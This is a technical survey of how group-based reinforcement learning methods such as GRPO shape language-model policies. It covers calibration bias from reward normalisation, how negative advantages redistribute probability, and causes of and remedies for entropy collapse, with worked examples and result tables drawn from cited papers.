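
The arcsine objective leaves the best policy unchanged when a problem has a fixed right answer, but not when the outcome itself depends on chance. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

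In a synthetic task, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and the model chose one of 99 tokens standing for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO drove the predictions to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below one half. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, was then trained on results from a real gene-editing experiment to predict whether disabling one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

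| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, gene editing | Accuracy, gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on whether the stated probability is above one half. Removing the division was enough to restore calibration (second row), so the division was the cause.

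A small example shows how dividing by the standard deviation leads to overconfidence. Suppose the true rate is 0.8, and half the answers in a group are 0.8 and half are 0.9. If the event happens, an answer of 0.9 earns 0.12 more than an answer of 0.8. If it does not, 0.9 earns 0.69 less. Since 0.8 × 0.12 is smaller than 0.2 × 0.69, the answer 0.8 is better on average. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the difference. The answer 0.9 therefore gets +1 80% of the time and −1 20% of the time, and its probability rises. The same argument then favours 0.95 over 0.9, and so on up to the limit. Many practical tasks, including predicting human preferences, have noisy outcomes of this kind, so the finding is a stronger argument against the division than the difficulty bias is.

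### Shared openings, reward scale and momentum

In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) write ten GRPO-like algorithms as one formula and prove three propositions about it.

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so if all eight answers in a group begin with the same words and every token has equal weight, the contributions to those shared tokens cancel exactly. Dividing each answer's contribution by its length prevents this. Suppose two right answers have 100 tokens each and six wrong ones have 400. The right answers contribute 2 × 1.73/100 ≈ 0.035 to each shared token and the wrong ones −6 × 0.58/400 ≈ −0.009. The opening becomes more likely, although it cannot explain why some answers succeeded. If the right answers were the long ones, the opening would become less likely. DAPO and CISPO divide by the total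 number of tokens in the group, which restores the cancellation.

Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the reward part of GRPO's objective is always zero on the first step after sampling, however good the policy is. Its gradient is not zero, because each advantage multiplies a different log-probability gradient. Fontana and colleagues therefore warn against using the loss to track progress.

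The second proposition is that multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the steps taken by AdamW, the standard optimiser. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. If a developer changes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100, the gradients and this measure both grow a hundredfold, so the steps stay the same. GRPO's division already removes the scale within each group, so the result matters mainly for variants without that division. The result fails when the loss includes a KL penalty, because larger rewards then outweigh the penalty. It can also fail when gradients are so small that a constant in AdamW's denominator matters. This constant is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$.

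AdamW cannot replace group normalisation, because it rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch. As Razin and colleagues point out, a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others. AdamW also doesn't affect the gradient claim, because the optimiser receives only weighted log-probability gradients, which it combines with those from earlier steps.

The third proposition is that momentum from those earlier gradients can carry the policy past the clipping bound. Fontana and colleagues calculate that, with typical settings of 0.9 and 0.95 for AdamW's two running averages, the first step after the gradient vanishes is about 92% as long as the last step before it. By the same formula, the fifth is still 67% as long. These figures assume that every token's gradient vanishes at once, but in practice clipping affects only some tokens and the rest still contribute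 to the update.

Fontana and colleagues suggest that developers might drop clipping, since GRPO-like methods also converge with one update per batch. This evidence is weak because clipping has no effect in such runs, so the runs do not show what would happen without it in a system that makes many updates per batch.

### Algorithms in current open-weight models

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which made GRPO widely known in 2025, started from the base model DeepSeek-V3 and used rule-based rewards for correct answers and format, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In their comparison, Fontana and colleagues list the R1 version of GRPO with both original divisions, by answer length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, still divides by answer length but no longer by the standard deviation. *Olmo 3* also subtracts the group mean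 without dividing by the standard deviation.

Other developers have kept the division by the standard deviation and changed other parts of GRPO. CISPO, which MiniMax still uses for its M2 models, averages over all the tokens in a group. GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues developed at Alibaba for the Qwen3 models, also keeps the division by response length and changes only the importance ratio.

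## Negative advantages and where the removed probability goes

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO gives every token in the wrong ones a negative weight, which pushes their probabilities down. Probabilities sum to 1, so other tokens gain whatever these tokens lose. How that gain is split depends on the probabilities the model already gives to the alternatives, not on the reward, because the checker scored only the answers the policy wrote.

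### Penalties on a likely and a less likely token

With a weight of −1, the logit gradient $w\,(e_a - \pi)$ becomes $\pi - e_a$. A step of size 1 lowers the sampled token's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability. The table shows this step for the four-token example, first when the policy samples B and then when it samples A.

| Token | Probability before | Logit change, penalty on B | Probability after | Logit change, penalty on A | Probability after |
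|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.09 | +0.25 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.08 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

The penalty on B raises C's logit but lowers C's probability, because softmax depends on the differences between logits and A's logit rises six times as much as C's. A gains all the probability that B loses, plus a little from C and D. If D was the right choice, the penalty on B was justified but still made D less likely. The penalty on A, by contrast, raises the probability of all three alternatives.

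For a small step, a token $v$ that the policy did not sample gains probability only if

$$\pi_v > \sum_b \pi_b^2 - \pi_a$$

The sum, 0.435 here, is the chance that two independent draws from the policy give the same token. Penalizing B puts the threshold at 0.185, so only A gains probability. Penalizing A puts the threshold below zero, so every other token gains. Because the sum never exceeds the largest probability, a small penalty on the policy's most likely token never lowers the probability of any other token.

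### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this flow of probability towards the most likely alternative the "squeezing effect". They were studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Other researchers had noticed that long DPO runs made both answers in a pair less likely. Ren and Sutherland also tracked similar answers and found that none gained probability during DPO.

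Their explanation starts from a single softmax choice. A negative gradient always lowers the probability of the option it targets and raises that of the most likely other option, while less likely options tend to fall. The effect is strongest when the distribution is already peaked and the target is rare. In the four-token example, a penalty on D gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. D loses 0.04, but A gains 0.11 because B and C also lose probability.

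DPO often uses answers written by people or by another model, which the policy would rarely produce. Training can keep penalising such an answer however unlikely it has become. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shifts probability to the model's most likely continuation and might explain why some models keep repeating phrases.

PPO and GRPO are less exposed to this distortion because they penalise only outputs sampled from a recent version of the policy. The policy samples D one time in twenty, so the penalty that distorts most is also the least frequent. But an answer with thousands of tokens will still contain some unlikely ones.

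### Concentration and dispersal

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, prove a more general result about the alternatives. If a step of strength $\beta$ penalises one token, the ratio between any two other tokens $u$ and $v$ becomes

$$\frac{\pi'_u}{\pi'_v} = \frac{\pi_u}{\pi_v}\,e^{\beta(\pi_u - \pi_v)}$$

The ratio of the likelier alternative's probability to the other's always rises. After the penalty on A, for example, the ratio of B to C rises from 2.5 to 2.9. Yeo and colleagues state the result in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. If one leaves out the penalised token and rescales the rest to sum to 1, a stronger penalty lowers the entropy of what remains, unless the alternatives all start out equally likely, in which case their proportions stay the same. The proof covers one step on the logits at one position in the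 text, so it does not include the effects of shared parameters or of positive updates in the same batch.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, argue that negative updates scatter probability across the vocabulary on hard tasks where most answers fail, the policy is confident in a wrong token, and it almost never samples the right one. Penalties then take a lot of probability away from the wrong token, and without a strong positive update to concentrate it elsewhere, they expect it to spread out and entropy to rise. They call this "entropy collapse", although the term usually means a fall in entropy.

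The two arguments are compatible in part because they concern different quantities. The penalty on A raises the entropy of the whole distribution from 1.03 to 1.15, because A no longer dominates, but it lowers the entropy among B, C and D from 0.90 to 0.85. The conditions in *R3L* resemble this case, since the penalty falls on the policy's most probable token. The penalty on B lowers the entropy of the whole distribution from 1.03 to 0.72, so probability becomes more concentrated.

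Even in the favourable case, "scatter" is too strong a word. *R3L* proves that the other tokens gain probability in total, but not that they share the gain evenly, and in the example B takes about three quarters of it. The rise in entropy may also be temporary. If the trainer penalises A four times in a row, B takes A's place, with the probabilities ending up at about 0.02, 0.85, 0.09 and 0.03 and the entropy falling to 0.55. If B is also wrong, no update penalises it until the policy samples it and the checker rejects it.

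Shi and colleagues also overstate how easily failures outweigh successes. They estimate that a trainer must multiply positive advantages by between 1.2 and 3 to prevent this. But advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so by the paper's formula, successes and failures balance at a multiplier of 1. Failures could still dominate if their gradients were larger or more alike than those of successes.

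Their experiments support the remedy better than they support the explanation. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GRPO earned an average reward of 0.720, and amplifying the positive advantages raised it to 0.807. The full method reached 0.928. It also has the model diagnose a failed attempt and restart from where it went wrong, and it leaves the opening that the attempts share out of the update. The team cites a stalled reward and a large drift from the reference model in the GRPO run as signs of dispersal. Neither measures entropy, and a policy can also drift by becoming more certain.

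### Penalties on confident and uncertain tokens

Yeo and colleagues also tested where in a failed answer the model could still recover. They took 20 moderately difficult math problems for each of two base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and picked two right and two wrong answers to each problem. In each answer they found one 32-token stretch with low entropy, where the model was confident, and one with high entropy, where it was undecided. They generated 64 new continuations from just before each stretch.

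The 4-billion-parameter model reached the right result 7.0% of the time when it restarted a wrong answer before a confident stretch, and 16.3% of the time when it restarted before an uncertain one. The larger model's figures were 3.2% and 15.9%. A confident stretch in a failed answer therefore tends to lead to the same failure again, while an uncertain one leaves more chance of success.

Their algorithm, EAPO, therefore shifts negative weight towards confident tokens in failed answers and positive weight towards uncertain tokens in successful ones. The average weight in an answer stays the same, and in the standard setting no token gets more than four times the weight of another. To separate the effects of the two shifts, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter model with each combination. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

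| Negative weight concentrated on | Positive weight spread evenly | Positive weight on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tokens | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| No particular tokens | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Uncertain tokens | 22.9% | 25.4% |

The larger model also did best with penalties on confident tokens, but its other results were less regular. When positive weight was spread evenly, penalties on uncertain tokens did slightly better than evenly spread penalties (27.5% against 26.8%).

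These results support the placement of the penalties but do not show that it works by protecting the alternatives. Near-certain tokens have tiny logit gradients, so ordinary GRPO is slow to remove confident mistakes, and the extra weight may simply compensate for this.

### Training on wrong answers only

If negative updates redistribute probability according to the model's existing probabilities, a model that already favours good answers might improve from penalties alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics. They trained it on 7,500 competition problems with eight answers per problem. One version learned only from right answers, each weighted +1, and another only from wrong answers, each weighted −1.

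The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is the test set that goes with the training problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
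| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on its mistakes scored within one percentage point of GRPO on both MATH and AIME when given a single attempt per problem. It also kept its ability to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, which training on right answers reduced. The MATH results are firmer than those on AIME, where the differences at 256 attempts are small and each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

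A second model, Qwen3-4B, solves 94.5% of the MATH problems in one attempt when its mode for reasoning at length before answering is on. When the model was trained with that mode off, penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, while training on right answers brought no improvement. This fits the view that negative updates bring out abilities the model already has.

The difference between the two kinds of training is more puzzling than it first appears, because their objectives are the same on average. Rewarding right answers raises the probability of a right answer. Penalising wrong answers lowers the probability of a wrong one, and the two probabilities sum to 1, so

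$$\nabla_\theta\, P(\text{right}) = -\nabla_\theta\, P(\text{wrong})$$

The baseline argument applies here too, since subtracting 1 from every reward turns one scheme into the other. A single penalty does not identify the right answer, but averaging the penalties over all the wrong answers gives an update in exactly the same direction as averaging the rewards over all the right ones. The differences in the table must therefore come from effects the average leaves out, such as noise from a limited sample or clipping when the trainer takes several steps on one batch.

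Sampling noise is a likely cause of the lost variety. Suppose tokens B and C are both correct, and the policy happens to sample B. A positive update raises B's probability and lowers C's, and this chance difference can grow over many batches until C's probability is close to zero. Penalizing a wrong token A raises the probabilities of both B and C, though the more likely one gains more.

Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declined noticeably when they continued negative-only training for hundreds of steps. It did not decline with the mixed version, which kept right answers at a tenth of their usual weight. Penalties alone may therefore help mainly for a limited period. The experiments used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and a model with poor second choices would probably gain less.

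### Penalties that spread to correct answers

A penalty on a wrong answer can also lower the probability of a right one, because all contexts share the same parameters. Suppose the trainer penalises token $a$ in a context where the last layer receives the activations $h$. In another context with activations $h'$, the change to the last layer's parameters shifts the logits by

$$-\eta\,(e_a - \pi)\,(h^\top h')$$

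where $\eta$ is the step size. The more closely the two contexts resemble each other inside the network, the more the penalty carries over. If a right answer uses the same token in a similar place, that token becomes less likely there too.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update changed the log-probability of right answers in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, they generated eight answers, kept the problem if some were right and some wrong, made the update, and restored the original parameters before the next problem. The log-probability of the right answers barely rose in many cases, and in one model it fell for a substantial share of the problems.

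The team then repeated the updates with every negative advantage set to zero. For many of the affected problems, the right answers now gained several times as much. The wrong answers to these problems were often nearly right. One, asked to count the odd primes below 30, missed only 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. Another had the correct result in the wrong format. In such cases, GRPO penalises a long stretch of sound reasoning because of one error.

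A baseline should produce some of this effect. As with shared openings, the weights on steps that appear in both right and wrong answers largely cancel, whereas an update without negative weights makes these steps more likely too. The outright falls are harder to dismiss, but they do not prove that the model became less likely to solve the problem, because the measurement covers only the exact texts that the model sampled, and other right answers may have become more likely.

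Removing all the penalties did not help overall. A model trained only on positive advantages averaged 39.8% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. Deng and colleagues therefore scored each token in a wrong answer by how much penalizing it would be expected to lower the probability of the right answers, and reduced the penalty only on tokens that scored above a threshold. In the problem about primes, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning.

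This raised average accuracy in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, is weaker evidence than its size suggests because it comes almost entirely from two small competition tests. That model's accuracy fell by 1.0 and 3.1 points on two larger benchmarks.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis behind the squeezing effect to GRPO and derives a similar score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) applies the theory to models that call tools, where the update excludes the tools' output but the model still reads it. In this setting, wrong actions harm right ones most when the two are very similar or when the policy gave the wrong action a low probability. An unlikely action has a larger logit gradient, so the same negative weight changes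 the logits more.

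## Entropy collapse

In the four-token example, a penalty on B made the policy more certain and a penalty on A made it less certain. Over a training run, such changes usually add up to a large loss of entropy. A policy that has lost most of its entropy produces nearly the same answer every time, which leaves few differences in reward to learn from.

The entropy at one position in the text is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

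Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1.39 nats when four tokens are equally likely. The example's probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 give 1.03 nats. Trainers usually report the average over all positions in the sampled answers, which is much lower because most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports that a search agent's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. A position where one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056.

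### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a rule for the effect of one small update:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Here $\Delta z_a$ is the change in token $a$'s logit. When the more likely tokens get the larger increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Under softmax, a small change in the logits changes each probability by $\pi_a$ times the difference between $\Delta z_a$ and the average change. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives the covariance rule.

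The table checks the rule on the two penalties, each with a step of size 1.

| Update | Covariance | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on B | +0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 (1.03 to 0.72) |
| Penalty on A | −0.17 | +0.17 | +0.12 (1.03 to 1.15) |

The predicted entropy changes have the right signs, but their sizes are only roughly right because the steps are large. With a step a tenth as long, the penalty on B lowers entropy by 0.025, close to the predicted 0.024.

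Cui and colleagues bring in the reward by averaging over the tokens the policy might sample. A token's logit then changes on average by $\eta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(s,a)$ is the token's expected advantage. Entropy therefore tends to fall when the policy's most probable tokens are better than average. Entropy can also rise, and *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, proves that it does so whenever the covariance between log-probabilities and their rates of change is negative.

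The evidence for the rule in real training is mixed. Cui and colleagues tracked both sides of it while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and the two curves had similar shapes. The covariance stayed positive and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confident choices were more often right. However, two curves that start high and level off look alike even if they are only loosely connected. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two quantities step by step in five training runs and found only weak rank correlations. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and AdamW rescales them. The rule predicts the direction of entropy over a whole run better than it predicts the change at any single step.

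### The feedback loop

Suppose A and B are both right answers and C and D are both wrong. The policy answers correctly 85% of the time, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.15. But the policy samples A more than twice as often as B, so A's logit rises by 0.09 on average and B's by only 0.04. In the next batch, A is even more common and accounts for a larger share of the reward, so the policy keeps moving towards A although B is just as good.

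Small steps lower entropy steadily only if likely tokens earn more reward than unlikely ones, so frequency alone does not explain the collapse. *STARE* (2026) observes that likely tokens make up most of the tokens in rewarded answers, and that reinforcing them lowers entropy. But reinforcing a rare token raises entropy by more than reinforcing a likely one lowers it. In the four-token example, a small step that rewards A lowers entropy by 0.165 per unit of step size, while rewarding B, C or D raises it by 0.24, 0.28 or 0.25. These effects cancel exactly when weighted by how often the policy samples each token, though large steps upset the balance somewhat.

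Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that a 4-billion-parameter model was consistently more confident in its answers with positive advantages than in those with negative ones. This difference explains why entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group sum to zero.

### Experiments on the causes

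Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, the set of about 17,000 problems that the *DAPO* team used. They used batches of 256 problems, with 16 answers per problem, and no KL penalty. The model's average entropy before training was 0.366. The table shows single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

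| Training | Updates per batch | Final entropy | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, ratio bounds 0.8 and 1.2 | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Same | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Same | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper bound raised to 1.28 | 4 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower bound reduced to 0.72 | 4 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower bound raised to 0.88 | 4 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
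| No clipping | 4 | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Positive advantages only | 4 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Negative advantages only | 4 | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Jin and colleagues base their main conclusion, that tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse, on the last two rows. Training only on those tokens left the least entropy, while training only on tokens with negative advantages left more than the model had at the start. They explain that most sampled tokens are already likely, and that rewards make them more likely while penalties make them less likely.

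This explanation is incomplete, because rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones push the policy in the same direction on average for each problem, so the covariance rule, applied to that average, predicts the same sign of entropy change for both runs. Clipping probably accounts for part of the difference. Rare tokens reach the clipping bounds soonest, because a given step changes their probability ratios most. When all advantages are positive, only the upper bound applies, and it removes many rewards for rare tokens that would have raised entropy. When all advantages are negative, only the lower bound applies, and it removes penalties on rare tokens that would have lowered entropy.

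The rows with changed bounds fit this account. With the upper bound at 1.28, as in *DAPO*, entropy rose above its starting level. Reducing the lower bound to 0.72 exposed rare tokens to more penalties, and raising it to 0.88 protected them. Clipping is only part of the cause, because entropy still fell by two thirds with one update per batch, when clipping has no effect.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) isolated the effect of clipping by giving answers random rewards. With clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, although it should have barely changed because there was nothing to learn. The upper bound had the stronger effect. The paper's proof requires one token to have nearly all the probability, which is common in language models. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the top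 token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a model with random initial parameters, whose probabilities are close to uniform, clipping did not raise or lower entropy.

Rounding can worsen the effect of clipping on entropy. Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Petrenko and colleagues show that the rounding errors make the computed ratio too high on average, because exponentiation enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper bound too early and penalised tokens hit the lower bound too late, and both effects reduce entropy. When the team removed this rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose instead of collapsing in a run with the *DAPO* bounds. They suggest that some reported collapses may have been artefacts of numerical precision.

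More updates per batch amplify the existing trend in entropy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, they made entropy fall faster with the standard bounds and rise faster with the upper bound at 1.28.

Jin and colleagues also varied the training data, using one update per batch. They chose subsets either at random or, to reduce diversity, from a few clusters of similar problems. Final entropy was 0.118 with all the problems, 0.029 with 616 random ones and 0.024 with 616 clustered ones. At most subset sizes, clustered problems left slightly less entropy than random ones, but the number of problems mattered much more. The 616 clustered problems gave a single-attempt accuracy of 45.1%, slightly higher than with the full dataset, and the team concludes that about 600 problems can be enough. That conclusion is generous, since the 616 random problems gave only 41.2% and the clustered subset reduced success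 within 64 attempts from 74.4% to 69.6%.

Collapse also came with overconfidence. Before training, the model gave its right answers higher probabilities per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A term that lowers entropy made this worse, and one that raises entropy made it milder. Even when Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model without positive advantages, leaving only penalties, its confidence in both right and wrong answers rose. Bereket and Leskovec found a different kind of overconfidence, in probabilities the model stated as its answer.

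### Remedies

Raising the upper clipping bound is the simplest remedy, but a fixed bound cannot hold entropy at a chosen level. ADAPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts the bound during training, raising it in small steps up to 1.32 while entropy is below its initial level and lowering it towards 1.2 while entropy is above that level.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. To score each token, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method removes the gradient from a random selection of high-scoring tokens. KL-Cov penalises changes in the highest-scoring tokens' probabilities relative to the policy that sampled them. The advantage helps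 determine which tokens get this penalty, but the penalty only changes the weight on a sampled token's log-probability gradient, so the gradient claim still holds.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Raising the upper bound gave 38.8% and 47.2%.

An older remedy adds an entropy bonus to the objective. The bonus changes every logit, including those of tokens the policy did not sample, in proportion to $-\pi_a(\log \pi_a + \mathcal{H})$, which is −0.31 for A and between +0.09 and +0.13 for B, C and D. It raises D's logit by the same amount whether D is right or wrong. The bonus's coefficient is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that values up to 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode, while 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not beat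 other methods. Jin and colleagues use an adaptive version from earlier work by He and colleagues, which applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount at every step below the target and shrinks by the same amount at every step above it.

Jin and colleagues propose multiplying the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a factor between 0 and 1. In the version that worked best, the factor starts at 0, rises by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2. The next table compares these remedies in their setting, with four updates per batch.

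| Method | Final entropy | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random removal of positive tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |

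Random removal drops the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but picks them at random from those with positive advantages. Jin and colleagues stress that the single-attempt results are nearly equal, but Clip-Cov does better in the other two columns, so choosing tokens by covariance seems to help preserve variety.

The last row is a method from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which found that words such as "because" and "however" tend to appear where entropy is high. The method increases the advantage at such positions to encourage exploratory reasoning. It treats the added entropy as a fixed number, so no gradient pushes entropy up. It only puts more weight on whichever token the policy sampled, which may be why entropy ended no higher than under GRPO.

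Several methods from 2026 act on the weights more directly. REPO, also from Petrenko and colleagues, subtracts from each advantage a multiple of the amount by which the token's log-probability exceeds the average for its position. With a multiplier of 0.1, an advantage of +1 becomes 0.95 for token A and 1.20 for token D, while an advantage of −1 becomes −1.05 and −0.80. REPO therefore reinforces rare tokens more after a success and penalizes them less after a failure. A controller doubles the multiplier when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above, and the multiplier can turn negative if entropy keeps rising. *STARE* also reweights each token's advantage, according to how surprising the token was. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) splits the total change in entropy into each token's contribution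 and balances the contributions that raise entropy against those that lower it.

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, filters whole answers. It discards answers with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it. Because this works within a few steps, they could compare schedules for the target. A constant target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then the model rarely failed, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few wrong answers. A range that fell steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked best.

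### Whether lost entropy costs ability

Cui and colleagues argue that a model pays for accuracy with entropy. In runs with 11 models, each 2,400 gradient steps long, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. Across their experiments, a simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When fitted to the first 36 steps of a run, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. It also implies a maximum accuracy of $b - a$, which the model reaches when its entropy falls to zero.

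The fit makes the curve useful for forecasting ordinary runs, but it does not show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so we should expect a close fit even if a third factor drives both. Cui and colleagues limit the curve to training without entropy control and note that other teams have seen different patterns. Using the adaptive bonus, Jin and colleagues showed that models can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and finished at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

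In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy collapse did little harm to single-attempt accuracy, which stayed between 42% and 46% while final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.884. Success within 64 attempts varied more, from 68% to 76%, and the two worst runs were among those with the least entropy. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in three runs per setting with a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the upper clipping bound raised success within 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). A policy that relies on one approach can do well on its first attempt, but further attempts mostly repeat that approach.

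Higher entropy is not enough to keep a model versatile outside its training domain. On a test of following instructions, Jin and colleagues' model met the requirements at least once in 64 attempts for 80.5% of prompts before mathematics training. After training, this fell to 70.4% with GRPO, 66.2% with the upper bound at 1.28, and 62.1% with negative advantages only, even though the last two runs had far more entropy than the GRPO run.

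The harm to single-attempt accuracy becomes clearer with longer training. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 samples and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2025 during training.

| Method | After 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Upper bound raised | 9.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 10.9% | 12.5% | 14.2% | 15.0% |
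| Entrocraft | 13.1% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

GRPO stopped improving early, while all three methods that preserve entropy kept improving. The test has only 30 problems, but the ranking after 400,000 samples was similar on a set of 500 easier problems. On that set, GRPO reached 76.6% and Entrocraft 79.9%.

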